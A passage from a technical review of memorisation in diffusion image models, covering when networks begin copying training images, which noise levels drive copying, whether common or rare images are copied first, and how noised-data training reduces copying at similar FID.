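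Marion and Wu summarise two results that connect the order of learning to the geometry of the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues argue that convolutional networks naturally build images out of wave-like patterns that adapt to the shapes in them. Shen, Hsieh and He, in *Manifold generalization provably precedes memorization in diffusion models* (2026), consider data that lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. They prove that the surface's location is easier to learn than how densely the data cover each part of it. A network could therefore learn what a plausible image looks like well before it could copy its training images.

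### Testing the explanations together on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu varied several of these factors in one set of experiments. They trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures, varying the batch size (the number of pictures used in each step) and learning rate. They defined the onset of copying as the moment when the test loss began to diverge from the training loss. They measured fidelity with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions along many one-dimensional directions.

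| Change | Onset of copying | Best fidelity before copying |
|---|---|---|
| More training pictures | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Larger network | Earlier | Better |
| Larger batches | Fewer steps, but about the same number of passes through the data | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | Later, after adjusting for the larger steps | Better |

A larger network and a larger training set have opposite effects on copying but both improve fidelity, so Marion and Wu argue that the ratio of network size to data cannot explain the results by itself. Their finding about learning rates agrees in direction with the theory of Wu and colleagues, but the improvement appeared during training, while the theory describes where training settles.

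The batch-size result conflicts with earlier work. If copying starts after a fixed number of passes through the data, the natural explanation is that the network has to see each picture a certain number of times. Bonnaire and colleagues had ruled this out for their networks by using the whole training set in every step. After a given number of steps, every network had seen each of its pictures equally often, yet copying still began later for larger sets. Favero and colleagues also report that the onset depends on the number of steps and hardly at all on batch size. These results may be compatible with Marion and Wu's, whose batches held only 16 to 128 pictures, if larger batches speed up learning at first but stop helping well before they include the whole dataset. These experiments do not test that explanation.

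Marion and Wu also found a double descent. They had expected the distance between generated and real pictures to fall until copying began and then rise, but it fell, rose and fell again. Between the two falls, the network had a low training loss but generated pictures whose distribution was far from the real one. The term "double descent" comes from research on classifiers, where the error on test data can fall a second time after a network becomes large enough to fit all its training data. The explanation for classifiers does not work here, because the distances to the training pictures and to the test pictures rose and fell together.

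Marion and Wu suspected the network was learning to remove different levels of noise at different times, but they found no such pattern when they examined the loss at each level. They noticed a similar rise in Bonnaire and colleagues' results for 1,024 faces, but saw none in their own experiments on ImageNet. Pai and colleagues found a peak in FID on ImageNet as they increased the size of the training set. The peak came just above the size at which copying stopped, where the networks produced new but blurred pictures. This may be a related effect, but it depends on the amount of data, not the length of training.

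### Are memorising and generalising incompatible?

Marion and Wu think early stopping and the proportional delay largely explain why large diffusion models do not copy. They define generalisation as novelty combined with fidelity. They claim it is incompatible with memorisation in diffusion models, though not in classifiers, because a diffusion model that has memorised its whole training set generates only copies. Shah and colleagues seem to hold the opposite view, arguing that a model must memorise some images to learn as well as possible.

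Most of the conflict comes from different meanings of "memorise". Marion and Wu mean copying the whole training set, while Shah and colleagues' theorem concerns fitting singletons at low noise, which a model can do without generating them. Even a model that copied every singleton need not copy often. In the earlier example of Zipf frequencies with 50,000 training images, a model that generated each singleton as often as its subpopulation should appear would produce copies about 8% of the time, and the rest of its images could be new. Copying also increased gradually in the experiments, so some networks copied a little but generated mostly new images.

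Both sides should also agree that an exact fit is harmful when the images in a rare group vary, as in the earlier bell-curve example. But some groups consist of a single image that recurs exactly. A company's logo looks the same every time. Any model that matches the true distribution must therefore sometimes reproduce the logo instead of generating something new, however the model is trained and even if the logo appeared only once in its training data.

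Disagreement remains about whether a network that stops before copying does worse on rare groups. The explanation for why copying comes late suggests that it might. A feature that appears in 100 training images affects 100 times as much of the training data as a detail of one image, so the network should learn it about 100 times sooner. But if a group has only one training image and has features that no other group shares, the network would learn those features no sooner than the accidental details of that image, and early stopping would lose both. This argument goes beyond what Favero and colleagues prove, though something similar happened in their grammar experiments, where networks with too few examples obeyed the highest-level rules only by copying.

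Some measurements of the loss on new images, the quantity in Shah and colleagues' theorem, suggest the opposite. Bonnaire and colleagues tracked this loss at a noise level of about σ = 0.14. It fell with the training loss at first, then rose as the network began to fit individual photographs, some time before copies appeared. Closer fitting therefore made the network worse at denoising new faces on average. In Sule and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, by contrast, the loss on new images kept falling. These averages do not separate rare groups from common ones, so they cannot show whether closer fitting helps with the rare ones. A direct test would compare how well an early-stopped network and a longer-trained one denoise new images from groups with only one training example.

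## At which noise levels does copying arise?

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* reports that most memorisation in trained networks occurs at intermediate noise, whereas Shah and colleagues argue that a model needs to memorise only at low noise. Both could be right, because a noise level can matter for different reasons. Fitting singletons at that level might lower the loss on new images. A trained network might overfit at that level, denoising its training images better than unseen ones. Or sampling might determine at that level which picture will come out. Most of the experiments measure overfitting or copying, while Shah and colleagues' argument concerns the loss on new images.

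Noise levels in this section are on the unshrunken scale, which most of the experiments use. A level of 1 equals 0.71 on the variance-preserving scale, and a level of 5 equals 0.98.

### Where trained networks overfit

In *Two Calm Ends*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues compared three denoisers for CIFAR-10: a network trained on all 50,000 images, a network of the same design trained on 1,000, and the empirical optimum for those 1,000. They measured each denoiser's squared error on training and test images at noise levels from 0.002 to 80. At high noise, all three had similar errors on both sets. At intermediate noise, the empirical optimum had almost no error on its training images but a large error on test images. The 1,000-image network also did worse on test images. At low noise, the 1,000-image network's results on test images no longer resembled those of the empirical optimum.

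They also added noise to test pictures, denoised them in a single step and applied the one-third test for copies. The 50,000-picture network returned no copies at any noise level, while the empirical optimum returned copies nearly 100% of the time below a level of 0.3. The 1,000-picture network's copy rate peaked at about 26%, between levels of 1.1 and 5.3, and fell to almost zero at very low noise, even though nearly all its finished samples were copies.

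A gap in squared error can look small at low noise simply because all the errors there are small. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, avoid this problem by dividing the gap by the training error:

G(σ) = (error on unseen pictures − error on training pictures) / error on training pictures

Across 64 noise levels, G was largest at intermediate noise and dropped sharply on either side for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It grew with training time and network size, and was much larger for the small CIFAR datasets than for ImageNet. After long enough training, the error on unseen images at intermediate noise began to rise while the training error kept falling.

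### Why the middle is different

Dodson and colleagues explain the pattern with two quantities, posterior weight and coverage. The posterior weight is the largest weight that the empirical optimum gives to any one training picture, averaged over noisy training pictures. When it is close to 1, the network can lower its training loss by returning a single training picture. Coverage is the chance that a noisy unseen picture lands among the noisy training pictures, the only region where the training loss constrains the network.

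The noise vector's length is nearly always close to σ√d, so noisy versions of a picture lie in a thin shell around it. For CIFAR-10, at least 98.6% of them are between about 53σ and 58σ from the original. Noisy versions of an unseen picture usually fall inside this shell only if the two clean pictures are less than about 16σ apart. In a random thousand CIFAR-10 pictures, the nearest neighbour is typically about 22 away, a distance that follows from one of the paper's bounds. Coverage should therefore reach one half at σ ≈ 1.4. The posterior weight is still about 0.95 at σ = 2.25, so coverage and posterior weight are both high over a range of noise levels.

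Dodson and colleagues call this range the danger zone and place it between about 1 and 5 for 2,000 CIFAR-10 cars and between about 0.55 and 1.3 for 1,024 small greyscale faces. At lower noise, coverage is poor, so infinitely many denoisers minimise the training loss. The network's tendencies, such as relying on small patches, then determine its output for an unseen picture. At higher noise, coverage is good, but the empirical optimum is almost a linear function that depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, so a network can match it without copying anything.

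This account does not settle how closely networks fit their training pictures at low noise. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, argue that networks approach the empirical optimum inside the shells and depart from it outside, where most of sampling takes place. At very low noise, a network that matched the empirical optimum inside the shells would have almost no training error, so G would be enormous. Kaiser and Kollmann found that G falls instead. They explain this with a simplified model of a network that can locate its training pictures only to within a blur of size δ:

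D_δ(x, σ) = (δ²·x + σ²·D*(x, √(σ²+δ²))) / (σ²+δ²)

Here D* is the empirical optimum at the given noise level. With δ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, the noisy input x has 99% of the weight, so the denoiser leaves training and unseen pictures almost unchanged and makes nearly the same error on both. At σ = 2, the weight on the input falls to 6%, so D* largely determines the output. When Kaiser and Kollmann applied this formula to points on a circle, G again peaked at intermediate noise.

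### Two studies of low noise

Vu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Control in Diffusion Models from Denoising-Centric Perspective*, link memorisation to low noise. Training usually samples all noising steps equally often, but they argue that each step influences the network in proportion to its signal-to-noise ratio, which is 1/σ² for suitably scaled data. Low noise would then dominate training, and they expect memorisation there because gradients from different examples point in similar directions.

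They assume this proportionality without deriving it, and it is doubtful. Their networks predict the noise, and always guessing zero would give an average squared error of 1 per pixel value at every noise level. Lowering σ from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 25, but a reasonable network's error cannot grow by the same factor. A strong training signal at low noise could also teach the network about edges and textures in general, which is not memorisation.

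Vu and colleagues tested their idea on Pokémon pictures, photographs of flowers and recordings of heartbeats. They trained existing networks further, concentrating on different parts of the noise range. For the pictures, more emphasis on high noise brought the output closer to the training data (correlation −0.74). They describe this as less memorisation and a better match to the data, but a smaller distance could equally mean more copying. They also averaged the distance over all the training pictures instead of using the nearest one, and by that measure a blurred average of the training set would be closer than an exact copy. The experiments therefore do not show which noise levels cause memorisation.

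In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) trained pairs of networks on separate sets of greyscale faces and gave both networks in a pair the same noisy pictures. With 100,000 training faces each, the two networks denoised in nearly the same direction at σ = 1. At σ = 0.001, the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.55, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

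This disagreement is not good evidence of memorisation. At σ = 0.001, the noise in an 80 × 80 picture has a length of only about 0.08, so a tiny error in the estimate can completely change its direction. A network trained on 100,000 faces also performed about equally well on training and unseen faces. Below a noise level of 0.05, its denoising moved both sets of faces further from the clean originals.

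Overfitting can extend to low noise when the training set is tiny. A network trained on 100 faces restored lightly noised training faces almost perfectly but made unseen ones worse. Pavlova and Wei then trained a network on just 10 faces, added noise of 0.1 to unseen faces, denoised them, and repeated the process on the results. Both rounds produced nearly the same image, far from the original face. Pavlova and Wei infer that this image was a training picture. However, they ran many denoising steps, which lets small errors accumulate, whereas the loss gaps describe a single step.

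### When sampling settles the picture

Dodson and colleagues exchanged the denoisers of their 1,000-picture and 50,000-picture networks in one band of noise levels at a time, and generated 256 pictures with each combination. The earlier example of an exchange at low noise was part of this experiment.

| Band exchanged | Copies from the 1,000-picture network | Copies from the 50,000-picture network |
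|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| Above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

The middle band of noise levels alone determined whether the output was copied. This band is wide, and its edges are approximate (an appendix gives them as 0.06 and 5.3). Exchanging only the levels between about 1.1 and 5.3 had a partial effect.

Leaving the danger zone out of training also reduced copying. For the 2,000 cars, omitting noise levels from 1 to 5 cut the copying rate from 78.8% to 0.7% and improved FID from 3.72 to 2.35. The sampler still passes through those levels, so the network's output there depends on what it learnt at the levels on either side. For the 1,024 faces, omitting training steps 100 to 350 out of 1,000 reduced copying from 75% to 9%, and omitting only steps 100 to 200 reduced it to 43%.

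In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) studied flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. They built a sampler that follows the empirical optimum from pure noise down to a chosen noise level, then switches to a trained network. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces, switching at a level of 4 or higher gave pictures as different from the training images as the network's own. Switching at 1.5 or lower gave pictures almost identical to the training images that the empirical optimum would have produced. For these datasets, sampling therefore determines the final picture between levels of about 4 and 1.5, within the range where Dodson and colleagues found the most copying in a single step.

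Low noise is harmless in these experiments only because the trained networks do not come close to the empirical optimum there. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024) tests a denoiser that has severe errors at intermediate noise but approaches the empirical optimum as the noise vanishes. On CIFAR-10, sampling with this denoiser still reproduces training images. Shah and colleagues consider copying highly unlikely if a model memorises only at low noise. This is plausible for ordinary networks, but would be false for a network that reached the empirical optimum at the lowest noise levels.

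A text prompt can determine the picture much earlier. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 446 prompts, each paired with a training picture. For 135 of the prompts, at least one of 20 generated pictures closely matched the training picture. The network's first estimate, made from pure noise, was already closer to the training picture for these prompts than for the others. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, had proposed applying guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect, only after sampling passes a transition point.

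Class labels have a similar but weaker effect. When Kaiser and Kollmann divided CIFAR-10 into more and more classes and gave the network the labels, overfitting increased and moved towards higher noise levels. A precise label or prompt narrows down the possible training pictures, so less information has to come from the noisy image. This limits Shah and colleagues' argument that the need to memorise disappears once noise merges the groups, because a prompt that names a rare group still identifies it at high noise.

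### Is low noise the only place where memorising helps?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as low noise. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with 300 faces, the boundary between low and high noise that worked best was somewhere between 0.4 and 4. Their high-noise range therefore includes much of Dodson and colleagues' middle range, and both groups recommend preventing memorisation in that overlap.

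The evidence about the loss on new images is less direct. Kaiser and Kollmann found rising error at intermediate noise, which shows that fitting the training set too closely eventually makes a network worse at denoising new images at those noise levels. This agrees with Shah and colleagues, but the error is an average dominated by common kinds of image. In the earlier calculation with one rare and one common group, recognising the rare group helped most at an intermediate noise level, about 1.6 on the unshrunken scale. Closer fitting could therefore reduce the error on rare groups at the same noise levels where it raises the average error.

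At low noise, training and test error differ only slightly, which supports the earlier doubt about whether networks need to memorise there. These gaps are averages, though, so they could hide an exception for singletons.

Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, show why a test must measure both copying and the loss on new images. Like Favero and colleagues, they compared pictures from networks trained on separate sets of faces, here 1,024 each. The pictures again grew less alike and could take on features of each network's own training faces, but this began while the loss on unseen faces was still falling. The one-third test found copies in fewer than 0.1% of cases. When they compared the networks' estimates at two fairly low noise levels, these also began to diverge well before the loss reached its minimum. A network can therefore depend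 somewhat on particular training pictures while it is still getting better at denoising new ones, though the improvement may come from other things it learnt at the same time.

A direct test of Shah and colleagues' claim would need a dataset in which some groups have exactly one training picture and many unseen ones. Researchers could train several networks on it and, in one noise band per network, prevent the network from fitting these single training pictures more closely than comparable unseen pictures. They would then measure the denoising loss on unseen members of those groups in each band, and count how often finished samples copy those training pictures. If the claim is correct, the restriction should raise the loss in the low-noise band and leave it unchanged in the others. A higher loss in the middle band would mean that memorising also helps at the noise levels most responsible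 for copying.

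## Are rare images the ones that get copied?

Shah and colleagues' argument gives a special role to images that have no similar images in the training set. If the need to fit them causes the copying seen in practice, rare images should be prominent among the copies. But in the most detailed experiments so far, networks copied images with common features first. In this section, "memorising" means copying unless otherwise stated. "Rare" can mean either that an image consists of uncommon features or that it is far from every other training image, and an image can be rare in one sense but not the other.

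### Three predictions

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, compare three predictions about the order of copying.

A diffusion model might memorise rare images first. Once a network has learnt the general patterns in its data, unusual examples account for most of the remaining training loss, so they have the most influence on further training. Feldman and Zhang found atypical pictures among those that classifiers memorised most. Several studies of language models have also found that rare passages make up a disproportionate share of the text the models reproduce.

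But each common feature appears in many training images, so the network trains on it more often. If an image consists entirely of common features, the network has less to learn that is specific to that image, and might start producing copies of it sooner.

Rarity might also make no difference to which images get copied. Bonnaire et al. and Favero et al. use a single training time to describe when copying begins for the whole dataset, as if the network became able to copy all its images at about the same moment.

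### Strings with common and rare parts

To test these predictions, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues needed data in which they knew exactly how common every part was. They generated strings of symbols from an artificial grammar of the kind that Favero and colleagues used. Each string starts as one of six symbols. Each symbol has four possible rules, and each rule replaces it with a pair of symbols. After four rounds of replacement, the string has 16 symbols. This takes 15 choices of rule, so the grammar allows 6 × 4¹⁵, or about 6.4 billion, strings. The training set held 20,000 distinct strings.

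At one chosen level of the grammar, the k-th of the four rules had probability proportional to k^(−α), which for α = 1 gives 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. At all other levels, the four rules were equally likely. A string's likelihood depends on the probabilities of its rules, so it measures how common the string's parts are.

The networks had 25 million or 409 million parameters and learnt to undo noise that replaced symbols with random ones. At intervals during training, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings appeared among them for the first time. Very few of these copies arose by chance. For α = 1, a generator that followed the grammar perfectly would produce a training string at most about three times in 100,000 attempts.

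The networks first learnt to make valid new strings and later began to copy. Copies of strings with common parts appeared earlier, and the average time to the first copy fell roughly linearly as the log-likelihood rose. Duplicates cannot explain this, because every training string was unique. The pattern held for both network sizes when the unequal rules were at any of the three lower levels, but not when they were at the top.

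A calculation that does not come from the paper suggests why. A network that has already learned the grammar has to store only the choices that determine a particular string. Suppose α = 1 and the unequal rules are at the lowest level, where there are eight choices. A string that uses the most common rule every time takes about 25 bits to store, and one that always uses the rarest takes about 41. If the unequal rules are at the top level instead, there is only one choice, so the difference is just 2 bits. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues likewise suggest that their measurements may have been too coarse to detect an effect at the top. They also suggest that the network may never form a representation of the top symbol.

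The rare strings in these experiments differ from Feldman's singletons. For α = 1, even the least common rule for a symbol appears hundreds of times in the training set, so the network has many examples to learn it from. The experiments do not test strings that contain the only example of some part.

### Long-tailed data and partial copies

If strings with rare parts take longer to copy, datasets with more of these strings should too. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues varied α and found that the larger network took longer, on average, to copy its training strings when rare rules made up a larger share of the data. According to Feldman's theory, memorising labels helps a learner most when the data are long-tailed, yet the network was slowest to copy such data. However, the tail here is short, because each symbol has only four rules.

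Gu and colleagues had found a similar but small effect in images. They measured the largest CIFAR-10 training set that their network copied almost completely, and it was slightly smaller when the images came from more classes or when the dog images included more breeds.

Copying also began later when the unequal rules were at the top of the grammar than when they were at the bottom. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that variety in abstract features, such as an object's class, is particularly important for delaying copying. But the delay may simply reflect greater total variety. With α = 2, the average string takes about 32 bits to specify when the unequal rules are at the top and about 27 when they are at the bottom, where they affect eight choices instead of one.

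The networks began to copy parts of strings before they copied whole ones. Each string has two halves of eight symbols, and even a perfect generator will sometimes produce a half that also occurs in the training set. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues therefore estimate the excess:

λ = (N_c − f·N_g) / (N_g·(1 − f))

Here N_g is the number of valid halves the network generates, N_c is the number of these that occur in the training set, and f is the share of all valid halves that the training set contains. If f is 30% and 440 of 1,000 generated halves occur in the training set, λ is 140/700, or 0.2. A network that copied a fifth of its halves and made the rest from scratch would produce this value.

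λ, calculated separately for each rule, began to rise before whole copies appeared, and rose fastest for the most common rules. A test that detects only whole copies would miss this rise.

Before copying began, the networks matched the true frequencies of the rules well. As it began, they started to use the most common rules too often and the rarer ones too seldom, a blandness that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call "slop". The output therefore became less faithful to the rare parts of the data, whereas one would expect it to become more faithful if copying helped to represent them. Stopping training when the test loss began to rise generally avoided the problem, but the rise and the blandness can begin close together. The bland period also lasted longer in smaller networks, which developers might choose in order to reduce copying.

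### The same test on faces

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as baldness or blond hair. They left out two attributes that were unreliable or hard to see. They then estimated how common each face's combination of the other 38 was, using a statistical model that accounts for the frequency of each attribute and the correlations between pairs.

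Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10,000 faces, generated 50,000 pictures at each checkpoint and looked for copies with the one-third test. Copies reached 29.2% of the output. On average, the network copied faces with common combinations of attributes earlier than faces with rare ones. A network trained on only 1,000 faces reached 98% copies and also tended to copy common faces earlier, but the relationship had a slight upturn that was absent for the strings. They attribute the upturn to the greater complexity of real images.

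The one-third test probably does not cause the pattern. The test is easier to pass for a training image far from its neighbours, because a generated picture can differ more from that image and still count as a copy. If faces with rare attributes are also more isolated, the test should make copies of them appear earlier, not later.

The estimated likelihood is a weaker measure for faces than for strings, because a face with common attributes can have an unusual pose or background, and a rare attribute can appear in many training faces. As with the strings, the rare examples need not be singletons.

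The face network also went through a bland period. After it had learnt to make good faces but before copying became widespread, its output shifted towards more common attributes. In a smaller network with 63 million parameters, this period lasted longer and FID got worse during it.

### Why isolated images may be easier to store

The case for rare images comes from the theory of associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and recover them from damaged versions. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, describe the empirical optimum with an energy function of the same form:

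E(x) = −2σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

where σ is on the unshrunken scale. The energy is low where noisy training images are dense, and denoising moves an image towards lower energy. Each minimum attracts the noisy images around it, which form its basin of attraction. At low noise, every training image has its own minimum. As the noise grows, the minima of nearby images merge. Two images a distance d apart, with no others near them, share a single minimum once σ exceeds d/2. An isolated image has no close neighbour to merge with, so it keeps its own minimum at higher noise.

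A spurious state is a minimum that matches no training image. Pham and colleagues looked for such states by training networks on 38 different amounts of data from each of four image collections. They found generated images that recurred but matched no training image, including a shirt with one sleeve, whereas the training shirts had two sleeves or none. These recurring images were most frequent at the training-set sizes where the networks shifted from copying to producing new images. Copies generally had the largest basins, recurring new images had smaller ones, and images that appeared only once had almost none.

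These experiments varied the size of the training set, not the rarity of individual images. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues inferred from this work that isolated points should be easier to memorise. Pham also acknowledges in a later thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), that the results do not prove that spurious states cause generalisation.

*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) explicitly predicts that networks memorise more in sparse regions of the data than in dense ones, so one model can produce both copies and new images. Its experiments on CIFAR-10 and CelebA measure sparsity by a training image's distance to its nearest neighbours. They assign each generated image to the nearest training image and calculate how strongly that training image dominates. This measures what happens when a generated image lands near an isolated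 training image, but not how early or how often that happens.

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, measured storage and generation separately. They give the denoiser a clean training image at a fixed noise level and repeatedly feed its output back in. The highest noise level at which the result stays close to the original is the image's critical scale. Suppose that an image makes up a small share θ of the data and all the rest lies at a single point a distance d away. For the exact denoiser, the critical scale is then roughly

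σ_c ≈ d / √(2 ln(1/θ))

Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale. For an image that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, doubling the number of copies raises the critical scale by only about 4%. During generation, however, the empirical optimum produces each training image in proportion to its number of copies, regardless of how isolated the image is.

To test this in trained networks, López Amado and colleagues added images from several collections to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with between 1 and 32 copies of each. The most unusual additions were coloured handwritten digits. They trained two models with different additions and kept other images out of both for comparison. The digits had unusually high critical scales even with one copy, whereas added CIFAR-10 pictures reached them only with about eight. But in 100,000 samples from each model, no image with fewer than about eight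 copies appeared, whichever collection it came from. Among the added images that never appeared, the critical scale flagged 88% of the digits and 26% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, using a threshold that would flag 5% of images the model had not trained on.

A network can therefore store a rare image without generating it. This would explain how isolation could make storage easier while common images still make up most of the copies. Duplication cannot explain the order in which the strings appeared, because each occurred once in the training data. However, the networks' growing preference for common rules would have made strings that follow those rules more likely to appear.

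### Labels that single out an image

A label or caption can isolate an image even if its contents are common. Gu and colleagues found that giving a network class labels increased copying, and that random labels increased it about as much as true ones. Randomly dividing 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures into 1,000 classes raised copying from about 10% to over 90%. When each of the 50,000 training pictures had its own label, more than 65% of the output was copies, compared with none from the same design of network without labels.

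This follows from the formula for the empirical optimum. For a given label, the weighted average includes only the training images with that label. If there is just one, it is in effect the whole training set, and the best estimate is that image at every noise level, even when the input is pure noise. López Amado and colleagues point out that a caption changes the weights of the training images in the same way as extra copies would.

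This kind of copying does not benefit rare groups. Random labels are unrelated to what the pictures show, so the ideal denoiser would ignore them, and they single out common pictures as much as rare ones. Gu and colleagues also found that FID was worse with random labels than with true ones.

The effect was weaker when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 1,000 pictures from ten ImageNet classes. When the prompts named the class, 10.7% of outputs were copies, compared with 2.9% when every picture had the same generic prompt. With 2,000 pictures, both rates were below 0.3%.

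Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, analyse the case where every training image has its own condition, as is roughly true of captions. They study bell-shaped data and a network with a random, frozen first layer. The condition predicts part of each image. When it predicts more, narrower networks can reach a low loss on their training pairs, so memorisation sets in at smaller widths. Given a new condition, a wide network predicts the average image well but loses the variation around it. Kim and Lee call this "malign generalization" and show that the variation disappears as the width goes to infinity.

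Kim and Lee saw both effects in U-Nets trained to enlarge tiny versions of CelebA faces to 32 × 32 pixels. The network produced copies of the original when given an 8 × 8 version of a training face, and new pictures that were nearly identical to one another when given an 8 × 8 version of a new face. Its output was varied in both cases when the input was only 2 × 2 pixels. An 8 × 8 version narrows down the possible faces, so a near-copy may partly be the correct answer, but Kim and Lee still count it as memorisation.

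Gu and colleagues caused copying with labels that contain no information about the pictures, whereas Kim and Lee found that more informative conditions make copying easier. These results are compatible because a unique random label still identifies a training image. An 8 × 8 version of the image also describes it, which leaves less for the network to store.

Captions could make rare images more likely to be copied in practice, because a caption that names a rare subject may apply to only one training image. Testing this would require comparing rare and common images with equally distinctive captions, which none of these experiments did.

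### Late copying and the need to fit rare images

Shah and colleagues' theorem could still be correct if networks copy rare images late, because it does not concern the order in which training fits the examples. A rare image could be valuable to fit but slow to learn. If so, as in the earlier argument about early stopping, if training stops before the network copies rare images, the network may also miss something useful about them.

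The order of copying weakens the inference that copying observed in practice benefits rare groups. In the experiments on strings and faces, the networks first copied examples whose features appeared in many others. A network can learn such features without reproducing any particular example, so the argument about singletons does not explain why these were copied.

The contrast with classifiers arises partly because memorisation is measured differently. Measures of label memorisation exclude whatever a classifier could have predicted without the example, but a copied image counts in full, even if the network could have produced most of it from what it learned from other images. The images that a network copies first may therefore be those that require it to store the least additional information.

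The coloured digits in López Amado and colleagues' experiment come closest to the images the theorem is about, but they were not true singletons, because each model trained on 36 different ones. The critical scale can be used to tell that a network has stored such a digit, but not whether storing it helps the network denoise new ones.

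## Does preventing copying make the images worse?

If a diffusion model has to copy some training images to make good pictures, anything that stops the copying should make its pictures worse. Shah and colleagues' theory predicts, more narrowly, that preventing a close fit to rare images should do harm at low noise but not at high noise. Researchers have reduced copying in several ways, and most also measured image quality, usually by FID. In this section, "memorising" means copying unless otherwise stated.

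### Training on noised pictures at high noise

Standard training uses the clean pictures at every noise level. Shah and colleagues designed a method that uses them only below a chosen level σ_n:

1. Before training, add noise at level σ_n to each training picture once, and store the result x_n.
2. During training, draw clean pictures and stored noised pictures at random, in equal numbers on average.
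3. For a clean picture, choose a noise level below σ_n and use the ordinary training loss.
4. For a stored picture, choose a level σ above σ_n, add enough further noise to reach it, and use a loss called Ambient Score Matching.

The last step needs its own loss because the network must learn to estimate clean pictures without having them as targets. This is possible because the best estimate of x_n is a fixed combination of the best estimate of the clean picture and the noisier input x_t. The loss is

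E‖a·D(x_t, σ) + b·x_t − x_n‖²

with a = (σ² − σ_n²) / (σ²·√(1−σ_n²)) and b = (σ_n²/σ²)·√((1−σ²)/(1−σ_n²)).

On the unshrunken scale, a is 1 − σ_n²/σ² and b is σ_n²/σ². For example, if the stored pictures have noise of 1 and the network's input has noise of 2, three quarters of the network's estimate plus one quarter of its input should match the stored picture. With unlimited data, this loss and the ordinary one lead to the same ideal denoiser.

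The noise in each stored image must stay the same throughout training. New noise on every pass would average out, and the loss would again be lowest at the empirical optimum for the clean images.

### What the optimum produces

Lemma 4.1 describes a network that minimises the ambient loss exactly. Sampling with this network from pure noise down to level σ_n always produces one of the stored noised pictures, each equally often, so the network has memorised noised pictures instead of clean ones.

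Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with a training set of one picture. At level σ_n, a sampler using the ordinary optimum gives a different noisy version of the picture in every run, so averaging many runs recovers the original. With the ambient optimum, every run gives the same noised picture, so averaging cannot remove the noise. They also expect noised pictures to be harder for networks to memorise, because noise has no pattern to compress.

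Sampling then continues below σ_n, where the network has trained on clean images. Shah and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the full procedure does not produce copies under reasonable smoothness assumptions. Some such assumption is necessary, because a network that reached the empirical optimum at low noise would produce copies whatever image it started from at σ_n.

The theory does not give a value for σ_n. If it is too low, the network trains on clean pictures at nearly all noise levels, as in standard training. If it is too high, the low-noise part of sampling becomes long enough to produce copies by itself. For 300 faces, values from 0.4 to 4 on the unshrunken scale worked best. These correspond to about 0.37 to 0.97 on the variance-preserving scale used in the theory, so "low noise" in the experiments can include most of the theoretical range.

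### Less copying at the same FID

Shah and colleagues adjusted σ_n so that their method's FID matched that of standard training, then counted copies. The table gives the share of generated images above their strictest similarity threshold for CIFAR-10, the face dataset FFHQ and a reduced version of ImageNet. In each pair, the first figure is for standard training and the second is for their method.

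| Dataset | Training pictures | Near-exact copies | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 56.6% → 9.6% | 25.1 → 23.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 43.4% → 26.3% | 10.5 → 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 0.08% → 0.06% | 14.7 → 14.3 |
| FFHQ | 300 | 47.9% → 29.9% | 16.2 → 15.1 |
| FFHQ | 1,000 | 33.9% → 7.5% | 12.3 → 11.3 |
| FFHQ | 3,000 | 0.46% → 0.42% | 6.42 → 6.46 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 25.9% → 5.5% | 50.2 → 47.2 |
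| Tiny ImageNet | 3,000 | 6.1% → 4.0% | 40.7 → 39.9 |

With 300 or 1,000 training pictures, the new method substantially reduced copying and slightly improved FID. Standard training on small datasets therefore produces more copying than is needed to achieve the same FID. With 3,000 pictures the gain almost disappeared, partly because there was little exact copying to prevent. The CIFAR-10 and FFHQ networks trained for 30,000 steps regardless of training set size, and copying starts later with larger sets. For 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the new method reduced copying only from 53.4% to 52.2% at the looser threshold of 0.9.

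The improvement in FID is less surprising given how Shah and colleagues measured it. They compared the generated pictures with 50,000 from the dataset, nearly all of which the networks had not trained on. A network that mostly repeats 300 pictures lacks the variety of the other 49,700, so its FID can improve when it copies less. They did not compare their method with early stopping, which can prevent copying with no extra downside when the training set is large enough.

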